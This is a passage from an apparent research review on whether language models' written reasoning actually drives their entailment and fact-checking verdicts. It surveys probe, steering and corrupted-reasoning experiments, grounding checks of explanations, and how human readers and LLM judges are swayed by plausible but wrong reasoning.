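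| Task | Accuracy, direct (%) | Accuracy, step by step (%) | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by wrong reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.996 | 7 | 68 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.996 | 1 | 18 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.910 | 24 | 36 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.748 | 6 | 32 |

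On anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the reasoning barely changed accuracy. The probe did much worse on logical deduction, from which Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the deduction answers while they write.

The removal test seems to point the other way, but it may understate how much the models needed their reasoning. It changed only 6% of the correct answers on logical deduction, yet reasoning raised accuracy there by almost ten points, so at least one in eight correct answers should have been wrong without it. The results probably differ because the worked examples in the removal test still contained reasoning, whereas those in the direct-answer prompt did not. Cox and colleagues note that this probably made the removal test easier.

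They also steered the models by adding a multiple of *w* to the activations at every word after the prompt. This often reversed the answer, in most cases far more often than adding an equally large vector in a random direction. Some models then invented facts to fit the new answer; one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others reasoned correctly but gave a verdict that didn't follow, which suggests that the steering had acted on the verdict directly. A weakness of the experiment is that the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the choice of the last word rather than a decision made before the reasoning.

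Other experiments have found that reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering reversed that decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU exam questions were predictable before it began to reason. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, its answers became predictable only gradually.

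### Evidence that the reasoning changes the verdict

Kou and colleagues ran the forced-answer test closest to entailment as part of a study of "some" and "or", which found that thinking makes most models read these words more literally. They cut each model's reasoning at points up to 2,048 tokens and asked at each point whether, for example, a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys do. They used 300 items for each word and ran each item three times.

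With no reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading of "some" in 35.8% of cases. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% by the end. The complete reasoning therefore reversed the verdict in at least a third of cases. In 67.4% of individual traces, the model gave the everyday reading at some point and the literal one at the end. The rule behind that percentage is lenient, because a single everyday answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough to count, but the fall in the averages doesn't depend on it.

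The pattern varies by model. Qwen3-32B showed no early rise, only a fall of 17.2 points after 128 tokens and 56.7 points by the end. Qwen3.8-27B's everyday readings of "or" fell from 38.4% to zero, but its everyday readings of "some" fell only from 28.2% to 16.7%.

Kou and colleagues also tried keeping the answer a model gives after 128 tokens of reasoning. On a held-out set of "some" and "or" items, this raised Qwen3-8B's rate of everyday readings from 1.2% to 20.5%, so the later reasoning had evidently overturned some of these readings. Kou and colleagues caution that cutting a trace doesn't reveal an internal interpretation or identify a mechanism. A longer trace also gives the model more computation before it answers, so the length of the reasoning, rather than its content, might explain the change.

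In arithmetic, a model usually can't give the right answer early in its reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their solutions to 200 GSM8K word problems. The smaller one, with three billion parameters, was right 1.5% of the time with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the whole solution. It had the answer after the first step in only 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the figure was 4.1%.

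Garcia's other experiments show how altering the reasoning can mislead an experimenter. He gave the smaller model finished solutions in which the steps, the final line stating the answer, or both were wrong. This table shows how often it then gave the correct answer, in per cent:

| Steps | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong | 95 | 2 |

The model relied mainly on the last line, which stated the answer. An experimenter who put mistakes into the steps but left that line alone would conclude that the reasoning hardly mattered. Corrupting the end of the solution would suggest that the last steps were crucial, although the model may only have been copying the stated answer. When Garcia removed the answer line, the damage from corrupting the end shrank from 76 points to 4. Reliance on the last line also varied with model size. On one set of 100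 problems with correct steps and a wrong last line, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong line 59% of the time, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so 1% of the time.

Reasoning about a summary often ends with a sentence such as "Therefore, the summary is consistent", so with entailment it is easy to mistake copying the stated verdict for using the reasoning. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-5 write wrong reasoning that implied the opposite answer without stating it. On logical deduction, 32% of answers changed, which is better evidence that models use the content of the reasoning.

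Dalton reports another sign that models use the reasoning they read. He took versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from three successive training stages and had each answer addition problems using reasoning written by another. All three were more accurate with the final version's reasoning than with the earlier two versions' reasoning, so the quality of the written steps affected their answers.

### Why a readable answer may not be settled

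These findings are compatible, because an answer can be predictable before the reasoning is written and still be changed by it. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, but wrong reasoning reversed 68% of the answers they had got right. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly". The model tends towards one answer from the start and keeps it unless the text contains a reason to switch. If its own reasoning rarely contains one, the probe will be right nearly every time.

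A probe may also detect something other than an answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that theirs detected general concepts, such as "impossible", from which an observer could infer the answer. When a model checks a summary against an article, a probe could predict the verdict before the model has reached one by detecting how many words the two texts share, since this overlap predicts a "yes" from some models.

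For this reason, a probe should at least beat a prediction from the text alone. *Why2Speak* (2026) applied this check to a model that has to decide whether to act or hold back. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUC was between 0.64 and 0.68, within sampling error of the text-only baseline of 0.63. It reached 0.98 only at the end. By then the probe may just be detecting the conclusion that the model has already written, so a high score there is not evidence that the decision came before the reasoning.

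Probes applied partway through the reasoning have a similar problem. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines whether they detect the final answer or only what the model is about to write. If a model is about to write "so the first claim is unsupported", its activations may contain "unsupported" whether or not it has reached a verdict on the whole summary.

A model can also contain information without using it in the expected way. In Dalton's addition problems, probes could detect whether the model had to carry a one into a given column. But when he replaced the relevant activations with those from a problem that had the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts produced the answer that the new carry implied. A more elaborate method succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. These results show that reading a value is much easier than using it to control the answer. They don't prove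 that the model ignores carries, because Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place.

Steering also failed on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. They could predict its answers about anachronisms with an AUC above 0.9, but steering reversed hardly any more of those answers than a random push did. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on the written text because their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered reasoning models successfully, but on tool choices, where Datta and colleagues found that answers seldom change.

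### Reasoning that favours the first answer

Even a verdict that follows from the reasoning may have been decided by a preference that shaped the reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate two stages:

$$P(A, R \mid Q) = P(R \mid Q) \cdot P(A \mid Q, R)$$

Here *Q* is the question, *R* the reasoning and *A* the answer. A preference for one answer can affect the reasoning a model writes, how it uses that reasoning to reach its answer, or both. Forcing an answer or altering the reasoning mostly tests how the model uses its reasoning.

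Wan and colleagues used a model's probabilities for a direct answer to measure its initial belief. They studied Mistral-7B most closely, on multiple-choice questions about common sense. When these probabilities strongly favoured one answer, the model's reasoning was shorter, included fewer arguments against the alternatives and was more likely to support that answer. The model tended to keep that answer even when it was wrong.

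They also had four other language models judge which answer each piece of reasoning supported. As Mistral's initial preference for a wrong answer grew stronger, its accuracy fell steadily, but the rate at which its final answers matched its reasoning changed much less. Most of the additional errors therefore arose while it was writing the reasoning. A test that altered the reasoning might well show that the verdict depended on it, even though the reasoning was biased towards the answer Mistral initially preferred.

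These are correlations, and questions that make a model confident may differ from others in ways that also affect its reasoning. The pattern still plausibly explains some failures in summary checking. A model that is inclined to answer "consistent" might look for the sentences that match the summary and never check the details that don't.

The bias may be weaker in entailment tasks, because the premise supplies the facts. Wan and colleagues tested three models on StrategyQA with and without the background facts each question requires. With the facts, the benefit of reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama 3 8B, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo 2 7B. However, McKenna and colleagues' results with random premises showed that models don't always rely on the facts they are given.

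### From other tasks to entailment

Few of these experiments used entailment judgements, and some are a poor guide to them. A model can often judge a pair of photo captions from SNLI at once, but it can't easily guess the answer to an arithmetic problem. Garcia's finding that answers arrive late is therefore more relevant to claims that need a calculation than to SNLI. Questions about anachronisms or acceptable behaviour resemble everyday entailment because the model seldom needs written steps, but they test general knowledge rather than whether one text supports another. Logical deduction is the closest of these tasks to formal entailment, and the evidence there suggests that the reasoning contributes to the verdict. None of the tests covers long news articles, where a quick verdict may rest on little more than a general resemblance between the texts and careful reading is more likely to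 change it.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, used an NLI dataset, e-SNLI, but tested what explanations mention, not whether verdicts depend on them. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a sentence pair and measured how far the model's label probabilities moved. In one pair, the premise is that four horses are pulling a carriage and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B first explained that the horses could be scrawny or not. Adding "joyous" to the premise shifted the probabilities sharply, and the model then explained that joyous horses are not scrawny. The inference is bad, but the explanation includes the word that shifted the probabilities.

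An explanation that repeated the whole input would always name that word. Siegel and colleagues therefore checked whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little effect. They measured influence by the total variation distance, where *P* and *Q* are the label probabilities before and after the insertion:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Their score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Zero means that mentions are unrelated to influence, and 1 is the maximum. Each prompt contained 20 worked examples, with the explanation either before or after the verdict:

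| Model | Accuracy, verdict first (%) | Accuracy, explanation first (%) | Correlation, verdict first | Correlation, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7 | 47.6 | 0.245 | 0.141 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.1 | 55.5 | 0.227 | 0.189 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.5 | 74.9 | 0.411 | 0.304 |

The explanations were somewhat informative, and the largest model's were the most informative. But every model scored higher when it gave its explanation after the verdict, where the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that the model used its explanation to decide. The test also checks only for the inserted word or another form of it, so it misses synonyms and counts mentions in illogical sentences.

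Explaining first lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points at every size, so changing the order must have altered at least a tenth of the verdicts. The order of the worked examples also changed, which could account for part of the loss. In Ye and Durrett's experiment, InstructGPT lost even more accuracy on e-SNLI when it explained first. In these older models, the explanations probably influenced the verdicts and made them less accurate.

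## Whether the stated reasoning shows when a verdict is wrong

An explanation can help a reader catch a wrong verdict even if it didn't influence the verdict. In an example from Ye and Durrett, InstructGPT was asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808 but answered Atzerodt, a mistake anyone can see by comparing the dates. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports an even plainer case, in which a model received the same mathematical statement as both premise and hypothesis. The model wrote that the two conveyed the same information, but concluded that there was no inference between them.

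*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this kind of usefulness to a reader "utility" and distinguishes it from faithfulness. An explanation's utility depends on what the reader checks, such as whether it supports the verdict or whether it is grounded in the text.

### Checking the explanation against the verdict or the text

Ye and Durrett read the explanations that InstructGPT wrote after giving its verdicts on 250 e-SNLI pairs. The explanation supported the verdict in all but three cases (98.8%), but 95 of the verdicts (38.0%) were wrong. Checking only whether the explanation supported the verdict would therefore have caught at most three of the 95 errors.

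They didn't rate these explanations for grounding, because many rely on common knowledge that isn't in the captions. They could rate grounding in their question-answering task, which uses invented statements about people such as Mary and Danielle, because each explanation cites two statements and a program can check whether both appear in the text.

When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 54.8% of its answers were right (137 of 250) and 51.6% of its explanations were grounded (129). In 89.6% of cases (224) the two agreed, meaning that the answer was right and the explanation grounded, or that neither was. These totals are enough to work out how often each combination occurred. If *a* is the number of right answers with grounded explanations, then 250 − 137 − 129 + *a* is the number of wrong answers with ungrounded ones, and the two must add up to 224:

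$$a + (250 - 137 - 129 + a) = 224, \quad \text{so } a = 120$$

The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| Explanation | Answer right | Answer wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 120 | 9 | 93% |
| Ungrounded | 17 | 104 | 14% |

Checking the explanation against the text therefore separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and a misquoted source is good evidence that an answer is wrong. Checking whether the explanation supported the answer hardly helped. By the same arithmetic, 56% of the answers with a supporting explanation were right, compared with 54.8% of all answers.

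The check is less informative in some other conditions. The following figures, in per cent, come from the same calculation. The last row is for HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, to which the experimenters had added misleading paragraphs:

| Task | Model | Order | Right overall | Right if grounded | Right if ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | InstructGPT | Answer first | 55 | 93 | 14 |
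| Invented statements | InstructGPT | Explanation first | 58 | 67 | 35 |
| Invented statements | OPT | Answer first | 40 | 57 | 9 |
| Invented statements | text-davinci-002 | Explanation first | 86 | 92 | 19 |
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | Explanation first | 62 | 76 | 6 |

In every row, an answer was more likely to be wrong if its explanation was ungrounded, but a grounded explanation was often only weak evidence that the answer was right. The two InstructGPT rows for invented statements suggest why. When InstructGPT answered first, 95% of its explanations supported the answer, so it usually justified a wrong answer by inventing a fact. When it explained first, 73% of the explanations were grounded but only 65% supported the answer. It could quote two real statements that were irrelevant to the question, then give an answer that didn't follow from them.

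In this task, an answer must be right if both statements are in the text and the answer follows from them, so a reader who checks both conditions will catch every error. The same is true of entailment in principle, but deciding whether a verdict really follows from an explanation can be as hard as judging the original pair. For example, in the e-SNLI ratings, almost every explanation seemed to support its verdict, so most of the errors must have been in what the explanations assumed about the scene or the world.

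### Using explanations to correct verdicts

Ye and Durrett also tried using the explanations to choose answers automatically. For the invented statements, they checked InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and chose the first with a grounded explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

For e-SNLI they trained a calibrator, a small formula that adjusts the model's probabilities for the three labels:

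$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

Here *p* is the list of original probabilities, and *v* is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise, a rough proxy for how well the premise supports the explanation. The weights *W* and *b* come from a small set of labelled pairs, and the softmax function turns the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. The adjustment can change which label is most probable, and so change the verdict.

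A calibrator trained on 128 labelled pairs, including the 32 in the prompt, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 68.5%. One that used only the probabilities reached 65.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from correcting InstructGPT's preference for certain labels, much as Yan and colleagues did with Qwen3.5. The explanations added the other 3.1 points, but they added nothing when the only training data was the 32 pairs from the prompt.

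Even the 3.1 points may not come from detecting bad explanations. An explanation of a "neutral" verdict often mentions something the premise leaves out, so its overlap with the premise may be low for that reason alone. The calibrator could have used the overlap as another clue to the label.

For HotpotQA, the calibrator adjusted InstructGPT's confidence in its answers so that a system could withhold the least certain ones. The metric was the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered. With 64 labelled examples, the calibrator raised this area from 64.4 to 68.8. A prompt without explanations scored 59.6.

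Word overlap is a crude test of grounding. In one HotpotQA example, InstructGPT claims that the manga *Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters. The paragraph about that manga says 24, and the 64 comes from a misleading paragraph about something else. Nearly every word of the false claim occurs in the right paragraph, so its overlap score would be high. Ye and Durrett suggest that a strong entailment model could do better. This could help even when the task is itself to judge entailment, because a short claim such as "*Seito Shokun!* has 64 chapters" is much easier to check than a whole summary.

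### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, studied this with 125 summary sentences from FactCC, each containing an artificial error such as a swapped date, name, number or pronoun. They hired annotators to grade more than 3,600 explanations that 16 models gave alongside the correct verdict, "inconsistent".

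One sentence said that Mary Berry, a former judge on a baking show, had announced that "he" would not stay with the show. GPT-4 recognized that the pronoun was wrong. Claude v1.3 did too, but it also objected to a statement that the article supports, so the annotators called its explanation partially correct. Alpaca-13B, a small open model, wrongly claimed that the article didn't mention Berry's announcement.

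Only GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's Bard gave correct explanations more than half the time. Nine of the 16 models did so less than 10% of the time. More accurate verdicts didn't always come with better explanations. ChatGPT's balanced accuracy with the simplest prompts was 84.3%, compared with 76.4% for Claude v1.3, but ChatGPT gave only about half as many correct explanations.

These results count a missing explanation as a failure, so they don't directly measure how often false reasoning occurs. About a quarter of text-davinci-003's explanations were correct, and it often gave none. MPT-7B-Chat had a similar share of correct explanations but was more likely to invent a reason, which Laban and colleagues consider worse because it could mislead a user. Several of the weakest models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their correct verdicts were probably luck.

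The same experiment compared prompts on these sentences and 25 correct ones. Averaged over 12 models, balanced accuracy was 70.4% with simple prompts, 71.1% with chain-of-thought prompts and 67.3% with prompts that asked for evidence after the verdict. GPT-4 scored highest with the simple prompts, at 91.3%, compared with 85.7% when it reasoned first. The paper's text states that giving the evidence afterwards beat chain-of-thought prompting for eight of the 12 models, but its table shows the opposite for ten of them. Small differences mean little because half of each score depends on just 25 sentences.

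A model's explanation sometimes identifies a real error that the dataset's label misses. Laban and colleagues examined 101 AggreFact summaries that were labelled consistent but that GPT-4 had judged inconsistent. In 80 cases, an annotator agreed that GPT-4's explanation identified a real error. At least 6% of the larger AggreFact sample was therefore mislabelled, and a score based only on the labels would have counted all 80 verdicts as mistakes.

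This method works for verdicts of "inconsistent", because the explanation names a particular error that a reader can check. An explanation for a verdict of "consistent" names no error, and as Laban and colleagues note, someone still has to check the whole summary. In Luo and colleagues' test, ChatGPT mainly erred by accepting inconsistent summaries, so its explanations would have been least useful where it made most of its errors.

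No one seems to have published how often current models reach the right label on ordinary NLI pairs through wrong steps. In Basmov and colleagues' small sample from 2023, half of ChatGPT's 26 correct verdicts came with faulty reasoning. In *MorphNLI* (2025), four people rated GPT-4o's explanations for 20 pairs from each of two datasets. The explanations received 92.5% of the possible marks on MultiNLI but only 62.5% on SICK, which has simpler sentences. Both averages combine explanations for right and wrong verdicts.

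For formal entailment, a theorem prover can check the steps. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had GPT-4o translate the premises and each step of a model's reasoning into logical formulas. The prover then tested whether each step followed from the premises, and whether the correct steps were enough to prove the verdict. This divides right verdicts into four kinds:

| | Correct steps prove the verdict | Correct steps don't prove it |
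|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | Sound reasoning | A gap in the proof |
| Some steps wrong | A harmless mistake | Possibly a lucky guess |

In one example from ProofWriter, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Two of its steps had no support in the premises, another contradicted them, and the remaining steps didn't prove the conclusion. Across 10,830 pieces of reasoning from ten models, the reasoning models, especially DeepSeek-R1, were more logically coherent than the ordinary ones, although their answers were similarly accurate.

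The method depends on accurate translation. On the two datasets of stilted English, the prover's verdict on the conclusion matched the official label at least 99% of the time. On FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to everyday English, it matched only 71%, so the method isn't yet practical for checking explanations of news summaries.

### Readers who trust the explanation

People often fail to notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged whether claims were true. Some saw ChatGPT's explanation, some saw retrieved passages, and some had no help. On the claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly, people who saw its explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people with the passages. Those who saw explanations spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims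 with correct ones, which suggests that they didn't examine the wrong ones more closely.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation reduced this reliance. But InstructGPT's explanations for e-SNLI almost always fitted its verdicts, so a mismatch between the two would seldom have warned readers of an error. The annotator who checked GPT-4's 101 disagreements with AggreFact had also read GPT-4's explanations, and may have accepted some of them too readily.

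Language models can be misled just as easily. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had one model answer questions and another judge whether the answers were right. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning.

The largest effects were on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-32B answered 500 of them and got only 35.6% right. The judge in this table is Qwen3-8B, and the two middle rows follow from the published error rates:

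| Result (%) | Answer only | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers approved | 63.8 | 93.6 |
| Right answers approved | 75.8 | 98.9 |
| Wrong answers approved | 57.1 | 90.7 |
| Judgements that were correct | 54.6 | 41.2 |

The reasoning made Qwen3-8B more lenient, and it approved nearly everything. It also made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as balanced accuracy fell from about 59% to 54%.

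Seeing the reasoning sometimes helped stronger judges. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct judgements from 75.8% to 84.0% when the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them, seeing the reasoning lowered Claude's share from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked plausible and well structured even when its answer was wrong.

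They also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. This cut Qwen3-8B's approval rate as a judge from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. The sentences have no bearing on whether the answer is right, so the judges must have been influenced by how well the reasoning read.

A judge of entailment is in a better position than the judges in this experiment, because it has the source text. They had to rely on memory and judge at once, without reasoning of their own. But seeing the stated reasoning can make a judge less accurate even when it has the evidence in view. A judge can check a mathematical solution from the solution itself, yet on 140 competition problems, half of them answered correctly, seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's share of correct judgements from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's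 from 95.7% to 90.0%.

### How well models find faulty steps

A model that looks for faulty steps may do better than one that only judges the answer. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, tested this on 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. They had a model replace one step in each with a plausible version that didn't follow from the steps before it. Three judges then assessed either that single step or the whole solution, and also assessed the original versions, to measure false alarms. The results are in per cent:

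| Judge | Faulty step flagged | Correct step flagged | Faulty solution flagged | Correct solution flagged | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 49.3 | 55.8 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 40.4 | 68.0 |

The judges were good at assessing one step at a time. When given a whole solution, they still detected most of the faults, but they also reported faults in 40–55% of the correct solutions. The balanced accuracy of the best judge, o4-mini, fell from 91% on single steps to 77% on whole solutions. A model used to check explanations should therefore probably assess each step separately.

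Newer small models also miss many faults. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested o4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on mathematical solutions with inserted errors. The models caught 51–61% of all faulty steps, including merely redundant ones, and 68–72% of the logically unsound steps. Giving the models the correct final answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, so having the right answer evidently does not ensure that a model will find the faulty step.

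Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as checkers of formal reasoning. For each step, the checker had to decide whether the premises proved it, refuted it or left it open. On the three datasets, macro-F1 was 45–49 for GPT-4o, 38–61 for DeepSeek-R1 and 84–94 for the theorem prover. Both models often rejected correct steps that combined several premises, and confused refuted steps with open ones, which corresponds to confusing contradiction with neutral in NLI. The scores come from only 20 problems for each model and dataset, and when few steps are wrong, a single mistake can change macro-F1 a lot.

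Both models did much better at judging whole chains of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues took 200 chains and altered some of them so that each of the four possible verdicts was correct equally often. GPT-4o chose the correct verdict in 81% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 90%. The alterations were cruder than natural mistakes, since they added a negated premise or replaced key steps with irrelevant material.

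Models may be worse at checking explanations of entailment verdicts than the mathematical results suggest. In Mittal and Arike's test, o4-mini caught 93–95% of the faults that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of those that moderately reworded a step, although there were only 37 of these. The faults it missed also contained fewer mathematical symbols, and an explanation of why an article supports a summary usually contains none.

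The judges had even more trouble noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps when it set the reference scores, gave 2.2. An explanation for a wrong "consistent" verdict can also leave out something important. In the airline example, it could correctly confirm three of the four claims and omit the fourth, and every sentence would still match the interview.
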